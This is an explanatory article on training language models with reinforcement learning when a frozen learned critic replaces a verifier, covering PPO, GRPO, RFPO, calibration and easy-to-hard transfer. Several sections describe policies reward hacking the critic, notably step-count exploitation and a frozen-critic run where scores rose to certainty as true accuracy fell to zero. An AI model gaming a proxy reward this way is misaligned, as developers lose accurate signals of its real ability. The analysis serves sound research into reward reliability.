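# Using a learned critic as the reward for unlabelled problems: how its errors are amplified and what limits the damage

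## Rewards, critics and questions without answer keys

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, use it late in training, mainly to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming. In those fields, a short program can often check whether an answer is right. Many questions have no known answer to check against, so some researchers propose training a second network, called the critic or value model, on questions with known answers to predict whether an attempt will succeed. Its prediction then serves as the reward on questions without known answers. The risk is that training pushes the language model towards whatever the critic scores highly, including attempts it scores highly by mistake.

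### The training loop

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy because, for any question, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. A response sampled from it during training is a rollout. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a cycle in which the developer samples several answers to each of many questions, adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers more likely, and repeats the process, sometimes returning to the same questions hundreds or thousands of times.

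The verifier decides what counts as correct. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The policy writes out its working and puts the final number in a box so that a program can find it. The program compares that number with the stored answer, 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming questions, the verifier runs the policy's code on unit tests, such as whether a Fibonacci function returns 55 when given 10. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Because the check covers only the answer, a response that reaches 77 through two errors that cancel earns the same reward as a correct derivation.

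The size of the policy update after each response depends on the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. The baseline is an estimate of the reward the policy would normally get, and subtracting it makes the updates less noisy. A positive advantage makes the response's tokens (the word fragments from which the model builds text) more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The common algorithms differ largely in how they get the baseline.

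### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a critic, which the developer trains alongside the policy. The critic is typically another copy of the language model, modified to output a single number at each token, a forecast of the response's final reward, instead of a next word. If the forecast partway through a response is 0.3 and the answer is correct, earning a reward of 1, the advantage at that point is 0.7, which strongly reinforces what the policy wrote. On an easy question with a forecast of 0.9, a correct answer gives an advantage of only 0.1, while a wrong one gives −0.9. After each batch, the developer also updates the critic to bring its forecasts closer to the rewards that the rollouts earned.

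PPO also limits the size of each policy update. Once the probability of a well-rewarded token has risen by more than a set proportion, say 20%, there is no incentive to raise it further on that batch. The limit resets with each batch, so many small updates in the same direction can still change the policy a lot.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the critic. The policy answers each question several times, and the group of answers supplies the baseline:

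advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whereas a critic can in principle distinguish a promising opening from a later mistake that ruins the answer. If all eight responses are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Many developers therefore select questions before training, keeping those that the starting policy solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

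GRPO and its relatives became the usual choice for reasoning models largely because they need less memory. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, count four large networks in a standard PPO set-up: the policy, the critic, a reward model and a frozen reference copy of the policy. GRPO removes the critic, so developers don't have to train a second model. Lambert adds that GRPO was also attractive because research had not established best practices for training a value function from a language model. A developer who uses GRPO has no critic to reuse after training.

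### Verifier, reward model and critic

The literature uses these names loosely. All three components can score a response between 0 and 1, but they base the score on different information.

| | Works from | Returns | While the policy trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A finished response and a known answer or tests | 1 or 0 | Stays fixed |
| Reward model | A question and a finished response | A quality score | Stays fixed |
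| Critic | A question and all or part of a response | A forecast of the final reward | Normally changes with the policy |

A typical reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same question, one of which a person or another model preferred. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the model's score and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score increases relative to the rejected one's. It uses only the score at the final token, so training doesn't ensure that the model's outputs at earlier tokens are meaningful.

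Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested standard reward models built on seven base models. They picked the better of two finished responses 84% to 94% of the time, but when given only the first half of each response, their accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, which is close to chance. The first halves did contain usable evidence. When Nikulkov added training terms that pull each intermediate output towards the final score, the largest model's accuracy on half-responses rose from 60% to 89%, with no loss on finished ones.

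A critic learns that kind of forecast from the start. Its target, at token t, is

V(question, first t tokens) = expected final reward, given those tokens and the policy that will write the rest

and where the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, this is simply the probability of success. The mention of the policy is easy to skip over. Take a half-finished proof that a strong policy would complete correctly four times in five and a weak one once in five. The text on the page is identical, yet the right forecast is 0.8 for the strong policy and 0.2 for the weak one. Besta and colleagues give this as the reason for treating the two networks differently: developers freeze the reward model so that the objective stays put, and keep updating the critic so that its forecasts follow the policy as it changes.

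Freezing a critic ends that tracking. This should matter least at the last token, where there is nothing left to forecast and the critic only estimates whether the response is correct. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on these end-of-response estimates in Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), a method that uses one frozen critic as both reward and baseline.

Some of the confusion over names goes back to 2021, when *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* trained a network to predict, after every token, whether a solution would turn out correct. The paper called this network a verifier but noted that its predictions "can be viewed as a token-level value function". "Learned verifier" is the safer term, because the network judged solutions without a reference answer to compare them with. Lambert's book describes a similar model, the outcome reward model,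 which also gives a probability of correctness at each token. An outcome reward model can have the same architecture as a critic, down to the last layer. The two differ mostly in their training data, since the outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled responses, while a critic ordinarily learns from the current policy's rollouts.

### Questions without an answer key

A verifier needs a label, which can be a known answer or a set of tests. Someone has to produce one for every training question, and Li and colleagues argue that labelling can't scale to the amount of reinforcement learning developers would like to run. For some questions, nobody knows the answer. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Questioning Language Models* that testing a program is often easier than writing it, whereas verifying a sum takes about as much work as computing it. A developer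 can therefore sometimes create tests for a programming problem that has none, but this approach doesn't help with arithmetic. Some labels are also wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, are incorrect.

A critic is one of several substitutes for the missing label. The simplest alternative is a majority vote, in which the policy answers a question many times and each response that matches the most common answer gets a reward of 1. Confidence rewards score a response by the policy's confidence in it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes one version, in which the reward rises with the likelihood that the policy assigns to its own text. A developer can also prompt a language model to judge responses and use its verdict as the reward.

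The vote and the confidence score have no outside reference. If five of eight responses agree on a wrong answer, the vote rewards those five and penalises any correct response among the other three. Several long training runs that used this reward have collapsed. A critic is at least trained on a verifier's verdicts on labelled questions, but how accurate it remains on new questions has to be measured.

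### False positives, false negatives and proxies

A false negative is a correct response that the reward marks as wrong. If the stored answer is "1/2" and the policy writes "0.5", a checker that compares strings of characters returns 0. Such errors are common. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer.

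A false positive is an incorrect response that is rewarded as correct, such as a faulty program that passes every test in a limited test suite. Language models acting as judges can make more obvious mistakes, and some have approved a response that contained only a colon.

Rule-based checkers tend to err by rejecting correct responses, and prompted language models by accepting incorrect ones. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, one of the surveyed studies found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of incorrect responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. One exception is a reward model for mathematics, which is more like a critic than a prompted judge is. In another study, it accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A critic's error rates also depend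 on the chosen cut-off, because it returns a fraction and someone has to decide how high that must be for a response to count as correct.

False positives matter most on hard questions. Suppose a policy solves a problem 10% of the time and the language-model checker above scores 100 of its responses, with the same error rates. About 8 of the 10 correct responses earn a reward, but so do about 30 of the 90 incorrect ones, so nearly four in five rewarded responses are wrong. A correct response is still more likely to be rewarded than an incorrect one (84% against 34%), so the training signal points the right way on average if the errors are random.

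The true reward measures what the developer wants, here a correct answer. The proxy reward is the score that training uses. If a critic gives 0.9 to a long, confident and mistaken solution, the proxy reward is 0.9 and the true reward is 0. The two can rise together for much of a training run. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

### How far the policy has moved

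Researchers often plot both rewards against the distance between the trained policy and the one it started as. The usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL = sum over responses of new probability × log(new probability ÷ old probability)

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they behave identically. If a policy begins half its responses with "First" and half with "Let", and training shifts the split to 90% and 10%, the divergence for the opening word alone is 0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. If training instead raises the frequency of an opening from 1% to 99%, the divergence is about 4.5. It grows fastest when the new policy concentrates on something the old one hardly ever did.

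Developers who train on a reward model commonly subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, so unusual behaviour has to bring enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty. Many reasoning models are trained without it. Lambert attributes this to longer training runs, a desire to let the policy explore more freely, and rewards that had become less prone to over-optimisation. The last reason holds reasonably well for a program that compares a number with the known answer, but not necessarily for a critic, whose errors may depend on features of the text that the policy can learn to produce.

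## How a value model becomes a reward

RFPO first trains a critic alongside a policy on labelled questions, with a verifier supplying the rewards, and then freezes the critic's weights. For each new rollout, the frozen critic produces a forecast at every token, and the forecast at the last token replaces the verifier's reward. Li and colleagues correct this forecast for response length and apply a cut-off that converts it to 1 or 0. The policy then trains on the result with PPO.

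### Why the forecast is a probability

A critic's target is the return, meaning the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards often discounted. If r(k) is the reward at token k, T is the last token and γ is the discount factor, then

return after token t = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + … + γ^(T−t−1)·r(T)

In reasoning tasks every reward in this sum is zero except the last, R, which the verifier sets to 1 or 0. The sum therefore reduces to γ^(T−t−1)·R, and with no discounting (γ = 1) the return is R after every token. With even a slight discount, such as γ = 0.999, a response that was certain to succeed would have a target of only about 0.05 with 3,000 tokens to go.

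PPO usually builds the critic's targets with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which can blend the actual result with the critic's own later forecasts. A second setting, λ, controls this blending, and λ = 1 turns it off. A 4,000-token response then gives the critic 4,000 training examples, all with a target of 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is incorrect.

None of these targets is a probability. The probability comes from averaging over many of them. Suppose the policy would complete a given prefix (the question and the text so far) correctly with probability p, and the critic outputs v. Its expected squared error is

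p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = (v − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on v, so the error is smallest when v = p. The ideal forecast at every prefix is therefore the probability of success. Cross-entropy, the other common loss, has expected value −p log v − (1 − p) log(1 − v), which is also smallest at v = p.

A real critic only approximates this. The policy rarely writes the same long prefix twice, so most prefixes have only one recorded outcome, 0 or 1, and the critic has to generalise from similar prefixes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, use extra compute to get more accurate targets. They have the policy finish each partial solution 16 times and train the critic on the fraction of attempts that succeed. For a prefix with a 50% chance of success, that fraction has a standard error of 0.125, compared with 0.5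 for a single outcome.

Once a response is finished, the true probability that it is correct is either 1 or 0. If the critic's scores are calibrated, a score of 0.7 means that about 70% of the responses the critic can't distinguish from this one are correct.

### Training RFPO's critic

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 45,000 worked solutions. They then ran 800 steps of ordinary PPO on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics questions with known answers. The critic started as a copy of the fine-tuned model, and they trained only the critic for the first 30 steps. The first 500 steps used 64 questions each and the last 300 used 128, with eight responses per question, for a total of 563,200 labelled rollouts.

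At the start, the critic's average forecast was −5.5 for an outcome that can only be 0 or 1. Within about 20 steps the average matched the policy's success rate, but telling good responses from bad ones took much longer. Explained variance tracks that progress:

explained variance = 1 − Var(R − v) ÷ Var(R)

It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for a critic that gives every response the same score. Over the 800 steps it rose from −32 to about 0.55.

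Many developers dropped critics because PPO tended to become unstable on long responses. Li and colleagues blame the way developers update the policy. They reviewed 74 of their own runs and counted a run as failed if the randomness of the policy's output collapsed or surged. Of the 29 runs that made several updates on each batch of rollouts, 23 failed, compared with 8 of the 45 that made one. The runs also differed in starting policy, response limit and reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of updates. Still, all seven runs that combined a single update with verifier rewards were stable, and a developer needs that stability to obtain a critic.

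RFPO takes its starting policy from step 700 and its critic from step 800. In those 100 extra steps, the critic trained on another 102,400 labelled rollouts from later versions of the policy. As the RFPO policy begins to improve, its responses should therefore resemble some that the critic has already trained on, at least while the policy follows a similar path. The critic also carries information from these extra labels, which the starting policy never trained on, so some of what the policy learns in the label-free stage may come from them.

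### Reading the last token

The last token is the last one the policy wrote, whether or not it finished its response. In RFPO's main runs, between 26.5% and 28.5% of training rollouts hit the limit of 5,120 tokens. Such responses usually contain no final answer for a verifier to check, but the critic still scores them.

Li and colleagues tested how far this can go by varying the token limit on responses. They measured precision, the share of responses scoring above a fixed cut-off that were correct. At limits of 5,120, 8,192 and 12,288 tokens, the policy finished 74%, 94% and 97% of its responses, and precision stayed between 0.89 and 0.90. At 1,024 tokens, it finished fewer than 1% and precision fell to 0.21.

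A simpler test would have missed the problem. Scoring only the first 1,024 tokens of long responses gave a precision of 0.88. Those tokens should look much the same in both tests, since the same policy wrote them. The tests probably differ in what counts as success, because the critic predicts how a response will turn out if the policy keeps writing, but under a real limit of 1,024 tokens the policy has to stop. A critic's score therefore depends on the length limit used in its training as well as on the policy.

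Getting the reward from the critic adds no computation, because PPO already runs the critic on every token to compute the baseline. If the same critic supplied the baseline and its raw last forecast were the reward, each token's advantage would be the last forecast minus the current one. Training would then reinforce whatever text came before a rise in the critic's forecast, and correctness would affect the updates only through the critic's earlier training. In ordinary PPO, a poor forecast mainly makes the updates noisier, because the reward still comes from the verifier.

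The last token may not be the best place to take a critic's forecast. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO and used its critic to choose among several solutions to the same problem. Averaging the critic's forecasts over a whole solution worked better than using the last one, perhaps because averaging smooths out errors at individual tokens. The model's solutions were at most 1,024 tokens long in training, much shorter than RFPO's.

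### Ranking attempts at the same question

The usual measure of how well a critic ranks responses is the AUC, the chance that the critic scores a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Overall AUC pools the responses to all questions. Within-problem AUC compares only responses to the same question and then averages over questions.

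Overall AUC and within-problem AUC can differ widely. Suppose a policy answers an easy question correctly seven times out of eight and a hard one once out of eight. A critic that ignores the responses and gives 0.9 to everything on the easy question and 0.1 to everything on the hard one has an overall AUC of 0.875 but a within-problem AUC of 0.5. It is useless as a reward because all eight responses to a question get the same score, whether or not they are correct. Within-problem AUC is the measure that matters for a reward because the policy can choose only its responses, not its questions.

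Li and colleagues saved nine versions of the critic during training and ran each on responses from ten versions of the policy. Every policy answered each of the same 512 questions 32 times. The table gives averages over the ten policies for seven of the nine critics.

| Critic from step | Overall AUC | Within-problem AUC | Within-problem AUC, finished responses only | Best cut-off | Scores outside 0 to 1 |
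|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.913 | 0.765 | 0.608 | 0.956 | 44% |
| 200 | 0.923 | 0.776 | 0.640 | 0.462 | 4% |
| 300 | 0.930 | 0.789 | 0.667 | 1.082 | 56% |
| 500 | 0.937 | 0.796 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 30% |
| 700 | 0.956 | 0.824 | 0.729 | 0.554 | 20% |
| 800 (used in RFPO) | 0.960 | 0.837 | 0.746 | 0.540 | 8% |
| 900 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.757 | 0.699 | 27% |

Overall AUC is above 0.9 from the start, mostly because some questions are much harder than others. Within-problem AUC rises from 0.765 to 0.842. The critic used in RFPO has a within-problem AUC of 0.837, so it ranks a correct attempt above an incorrect one at the same problem about five times in six. Length alone doesn't explain this, since a rule that always prefers the shorter response scores only 0.583.

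The within-problem AUC of 0.837 somewhat overstates how well the critic ranks responses. Responses that hit the length limit are correct only 8% to 14% of the time, so some comparisons are easy when a question has both finished and unfinished attempts. Among finished responses alone, the AUC is 0.746, which means the critic puts about one in four pairs of correct and incorrect responses in the wrong order. It ranks unfinished attempts well against each other, with a within-problem AUC of 0.832, so it isn't merely detecting that a response was cut off.

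Explained variance correlated strongly with within-problem AUC across the nine critics (0.91 for the values logged during training). Li and colleagues propose explained variance as a readily available indicator of when a critic is good enough. That is plausible, but all nine critics come from one run in which both measures improved over time, and two rising quantities tend to correlate.

They also cut 1,024 responses at various lengths and scored the fragments against the eventual outcome:

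| Tokens visible | Overall AUC | Within-problem AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 |
| 3,072 | 0.969 | 0.735 |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 |

After 256 tokens, the critic can estimate how hard the question is but can barely tell one attempt from another. Differences between questions account for 99.6% of the variation in its scores at that point. It gets better at separating attempts as it processes more of the reasoning. By 4,096 tokens, 62% of the responses had finished, so part of the improvement comes from having a final answer to assess. But within-problem AUC was also 0.84 among the unfinished responses. The within-problem figures come from at most 46 questions, because the policy got the other 82 always right or always wrong, and the figure for unfinished responses comes from only 30.

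A critic that ranks whole attempts well can still be wrong about individual steps. *TPPO* (2026) gives examples in which a standard PPO critic's forecast moves in the opposite direction from the actual chance of success, as estimated by sampling many completions before and after a step. Such a critic predicts the value of each prefix separately, without modelling how the value changes from one prefix to the next. The paper's alternative critic outputs a change at each token, adds up the changes on a log-odds scale and converts the total to a probability. The published examples don't show how common the errors are, but they are a reason to be cautious about using a critic's token-by-token changes to assign credit to steps.

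### A good ranking on a shifting scale

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.5 to every score would leave it unchanged, even though a response with a 40% chance of success would now score 0.9 instead of 0.4. RFPO's critic can drift in this way because nothing forces its output to stay between 0 and 1.

The best cut-off in the first table shows how much the scale moved. It is the score that best separates correct from incorrect responses, counting errors on each kind equally. Between steps 200 and 300, the critic's ranking improved slightly, but the best cut-off rose from 0.46 to 1.08. More than half of the step-300 critic's scores were below 0 or above 1, so they could not be probabilities. With the cut-off fixed at about 0.52, precision fell from 0.80 to 0.54 over the same steps, so nearly half of the responses counted as correct at step 300 would have been wrong.

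Training from step 700 to step 800 improved the critic's scale more clearly than its ranking. Within-problem AUC rose by 0.013, less than the margin of error on a single measurement, while the share of scores outside 0 to 1 fell from 20% to 8%. By step 900 that share had risen to 27%, so longer training doesn't reliably fix the scale. A developer who wants to use the score as a probability, or compare it with a cut-off, has to calibrate the particular critic that will supply the reward.

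### What freezing saves

Freezing the critic removes one of the two network updates in each PPO step. If the policy and critic each have P parameters and a batch contains T tokens, a forward pass through either network takes about 2PT operations and a full update takes about 6PT. Excluding response generation, PPO needs 16PT operations for one forward pass and one update of each network. RFPO skips the critic's update, so it needs 10PT.

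Generation takes the same time either way, so the measured saving is smaller. Li and colleagues report that median step time fell 28%, from 582 to 421 seconds, and that peak memory fell by 9.4 GB per GPU. A 300-step run took 281 GPU-hours instead of 388.

Training the critic took 800 steps and 901 GPU-hours. If all of that time counted against RFPO, it would take more than eight runs to save as much. But those steps also produced the starting policy, which a developer would need anyway, and only the last 100 were solely for the critic. At the usual PPO step time, those 100 steps take about 130 GPU-hours, slightly more than one RFPO run saves. These savings are relative to PPO. GRPO doesn't train a critic either, so a developer already using it would adopt RFPO to save labels rather than computing time.

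### Other uses of value models

Researchers have reused value models in other ways, which differ in how hard the policy can push against the model's errors.

The mildest use of a value model is to choose between finished answers. Sareen and colleagues train one language model both to solve problems and to judge whether solutions are correct, a method called RL^V. Reinforcement learning already produces solutions with correctness labels, which they reuse to train the model to answer "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. At test time the model writes many solutions to a problem, and the probability it gives to "Yes" after each one is that solution's score. With 512 solutions per problem, accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 4% higher than when they prompted a model without this training to act as the judge.

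Solving and verifying use the same model parameters, and improving one can worsen the other. In the GRPO version, putting more weight on verification raised the model's accuracy as a verifier from about 50% to 80%, but cut its accuracy at solving problems from about 54% to 35%. This conflict was much milder with another algorithm. RFPO avoids it by using a separate network for the critic, which must also be kept in memory.

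RL^V's score is never used as a training reward, so the model doesn't learn to write more solutions that trigger the score's errors. An error can promote a wrong solution only if the model has already written one that triggers it. Even so, adding up the scores of all solutions that reached the same answer worked better than picking the single highest-scoring solution when the model that wrote short solutions produced eight or more per problem. A single mistaken high score counts for less in such a vote.

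Liu and colleagues' method, Direct Advantage Policy Optimization, trains the policy using scores from a fixed critic. It samples several possible next steps for a partial solution, scores each with the critic and subtracts the average score to get each step's advantage. If three steps score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their advantages are 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The method skips partial solutions whose best and worst steps differ by less than 0.1 in score, since the critic's own error could account for so small a gap. It also trains on a dataset collected in advance, so the policy can't be rewarded for generating new text that the critic overrates. On the MATH test set, the method raised the accuracy of a strong 7-billion-parameter model from 83.4% to 84.9%.

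In the same paper, Liu and colleagues warn against using a value function as a reward. They argue that this changes the goal of training and easily leads to severe reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without doing the task better. They point to earlier experiments in which the policy exploited the number of reasoning steps. A value already represents all the reward still to come, so adding it at every step counts the same success many times. A solution with five steps valued at 0.9 each would earn 4.5, while a rambling one with twenty steps valued at 0.6 each would earn 12.

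RFPO reads the value once per response, so adding steps doesn't multiply the reward. The other part of the warning still applies, because the policy is now trained to get a high score from the critic instead of a correct answer. The reward can also affect length in a different way. When Li and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, the policy learned to write much shorter responses.

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) is the harshest test of a frozen critic. A flow language model starts with random numbers in every position, refines them all together over a series of steps, and converts them to words only at the end, instead of writing one token after another. That conversion makes it impossible to calculate directly how a small change in the numbers would affect the verifier's verdict, so Han and colleagues train a critic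 to predict the verdict from the half-refined numbers. They then calculate which small change would raise the critic's score and update the policy in that direction.

The standard version of the method freezes most of the critic but keeps training its final layers on newly verified responses after each policy update. On Game24, a puzzle in which the solver combines four given numbers into an expression equal to 24, this raised accuracy from 44% to about 58%.

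They then repeated the run with the whole critic frozen. Before the run, the critic's scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual outcomes, and when it chose between several attempts at the same puzzle, its top choice was correct 94% of the time, against 55% for a random choice. During the run, the policy's accuracy rose to 49% and then collapsed to 0.5%. The critic's average score on the training batch went from about 3 on the log-odds scale, equivalent to a 95% chance of success, to more than 80, which is indistinguishable from certainty, while the batch's true success rate fell from 78% to zero. Training the critic on more rollouts beforehand didn't prevent the collapse.

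RFPO puts less optimization pressure on its critic. Its policy learns only from the scores of responses it has written, not from information about which small change would raise the score fastest. Scores far above the cut-off also earn no more reward than scores just above it. The three main RFPO runs lasted 310 to 378 steps without a comparable collapse. However, the flow-model result shows that a critic can predict outcomes very well on the starting policy's responses and still fail completely as a fixed reward. Han and colleagues prevented this failure by retraining the critic's final layers on verified responses throughout the run, which requires a verifier that works on the training questions.

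## Whether the critic's judgement carries over to new questions

A critic that ranks responses well on the questions it trained on may do worse on others. The easiest test is to have it score new responses to its training questions. A harder test uses similar new questions, such as unseen problems from the same collection, and the hardest uses questions that are more difficult or come from another subject. The developer already has answers to the training questions and can check responses to them with a verifier, so the critic's usefulness as a reward depends on how well it judges responses to new questions.

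### What RFPO's question set tests

Li and colleagues trained RFPO's critic on DAPO-Math-17k. They name no other question set for the label-free stage that followed, and they don't describe any held-out questions for their tests of the critic's ranking. They therefore appear to have tested the critic only on new responses to questions it had already seen in training. "Label-free" here means that the training loop didn't use the answers, although they existed and the critic had already been trained on them.

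The critic trained repeatedly on the same questions. Over 800 steps, its training drew 70,400 questions from a set of about 17,000, so each came up about four times and the critic trained on roughly 33 graded responses to it. That may be enough to memorise which final answers earn a reward on some questions. The critic would then be judging responses partly by matching them to memorised answers, which it couldn't do on a new question. Memorised success rates for each question could also explain some of its ability to predict outcomes from the first 256 tokens. A developer could check by withholding, say, 3,000 of the 17,000 questions from the critic's training and comparing its within-problem AUC on those questions with its AUC on the rest.

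On familiar questions, the critic's ranking accuracy changed little as the policy trained. Li and colleagues used the critic to score rollouts from two of the RFPO runs at intervals over 310 steps. Its overall AUC changed by +0.001 per 100 steps in one run and −0.006 in the other, and neither trend was statistically significant. This was a fairly easy test, because overall AUC gives the critic credit for recognising hard questions and the policy didn't improve much. The policy's success rate on the training questions rose from about 52% to between 53% and 54%, so the critic never had to judge a policy much stronger than those it had trained on.

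Li and colleagues tested the trained policy on new questions from three mathematics competitions and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. After 300 training steps, its average accuracy had risen from 40.0% to 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for PPO with a verifier. These tests show how far the policy's skills carry over, but the critic played no part in them, so they don't show whether it could have supplied a sound reward on the same questions.

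### New questions of the same kind

In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a learned verifier on unseen questions from the same collection as its training data. They started with a small language model (0.5 billion parameters) and 200 labelled problems from Orca-Math, a set of mathematics word problems. The model answered the 200 problems, and they trained a copy of it as the verifier, to output "true" after correct solutions and "false" after incorrect ones. The original model then answered 100,000 unlabelled problems. Kato and colleagues kept the solutions that the verifier judged correct with the most confidence, and fine-tuned the original model on those and the 200 labelled examples.

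| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| 200 labelled problems | 26.6% |
| 200 labelled, plus all 100,000 unlabelled solutions | 25.6% |
| 200 labelled, plus 34,731 solutions judged correct | 27.4% |
| 200 labelled, plus the 2,911 judged correct most confidently | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labelled problems | 30.6% |

The learned verifier's judgement carried over to new problems to some extent, since training on unfiltered solutions achieved almost nothing, but it was far from accurate. If the model solved about 25% of the unlabelled problems, as it did on the test, at least 9,500 of the 34,731 solutions judged correct were wrong. Most of the benefit came from keeping only the most confident verdicts.

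The figure of 200 labels understates the supervision, because Kato and colleagues used another 500 labelled problems to decide when to stop training and how strict to make the filter. The test had only 500 problems, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap between 30.1% and 30.6% could easily be due to chance. A second experiment, on questions about images, followed the same pattern. With 200 labels and the filter, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 54.1%, compared with 54.5% with 2,000 labels.

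In both experiments, the learned verifier only filtered a fixed set of solutions. The results are good evidence that a verifier's judgement can carry over to similar questions, but they don't show that the same verifier would stay reliable when used as a reward in reinforcement learning.

### Why judging might transfer better than solving

Using a critic on questions harder than those it was trained on assumes that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take a very long time, but multiplying the proposed factors to check them is quick. A hard mathematics problem may need one unusual idea and twenty steps of routine algebra. The solver has to find the idea, while the critic only has to confirm that each written step follows from the ones before, and many of those steps look like steps in easier problems.

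However, a judge can be less reliable on longer solutions even if it checks each step equally well. Suppose it wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps and rejects any solution where it objects to a step. If these mistakes are independent, it rejects about 10% of correct five-step solutions and 33% of correct twenty-step ones.

A critic may also judge a solution without checking its steps. Its training rewards only accurate predictions, and on easy questions it may predict well from cues such as a short solution or a tidy final number. Those cues could fail on hard questions even if each step were no harder to check.

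### Training on easy problems and rewarding on hard ones

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. For levels 1 to 3 they trained with the questions, solutions and answers, and for levels 4 and 5 with only the questions, as if nobody knew the answers. The models were versions of Llemma, a mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters.

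They trained three types of evaluator on the easy levels. The outcome reward model is the closest to a critic. The process reward model judges whether each step is correct, and a combined model learns from both outcome and step labels.

The evaluators transferred well when they only had to choose among finished solutions. Sun and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a vote on the answer, weighting each solution by its evaluator score. This beat an unweighted majority vote, and by a larger margin on the hard levels than on the easy ones. Selecting by score also helped in programming. An outcome reward model trained only on introductory problems scored 16 programs that a 34-billion-parameter model wrote for each interview-level problem. Submitting the best-scoring program solved 10.7% of the problems, compared with 6.0% when the model wrote a single program. At least one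 of the 16 was correct on 18.3% of the problems, so the evaluator picked a correct program in somewhat more than half of the cases where there was one.

With the process reward model as the reward for reinforcement learning, the best 7-billion-parameter policy scored 34.0% on MATH500, a 500-problem test covering all five difficulty levels. The best earlier model of this kind, whose developers had used labels from every level, scored 33.0%. The difference is five problems, well within the margin of error. Matching the earlier model without training on any hard labels is less impressive when the easy and hard levels are scored separately.

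| Training method | Questions | Known answers used for | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | Easy | Easy | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO, no evaluator | Easy | Easy | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| PPO, no evaluator | All | All | 50.8% | 13.4% | 31.2% |
| PPO with evaluator | All | Easy | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO with evaluator | Easy | Easy | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
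| DPO with evaluator | All | Easy | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |
| DPO with evaluator | All | All | 47.9% | 12.2% | 29.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from easy problems. The percentages imply that PPO with the evaluator raised the number of easy problems solved from 105 to 128 out of 238, and the number of hard ones from 39 to 42 out of 262. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of better and worse responses instead of a numerical reward, reached the same scores without using any hard problems in training.

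Adding hard questions to DPO lowered its overall score to 29.2%, both when the evaluator judged the answers and when Sun and colleagues used the known answers. The evaluator's mistakes may therefore not explain the drop. PPO without an evaluator also did slightly worse with correct labels for every level than with easy questions alone. The hard questions may have been too difficult for this policy to learn from, whatever the source of the reward. If so, we can't tell from this experiment how well the evaluator would work as a reward on hard questions that the policy can learn from.

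Some labels for hard problems also influenced training indirectly, because Sun and colleagues chose when to stop each run by measuring accuracy on 500 labelled validation problems drawn from all five difficulty levels. This protects against a reward that starts to make the policy worse late in training, but a developer without answers to hard problems wouldn't have that protection.

### A larger judge on web questions

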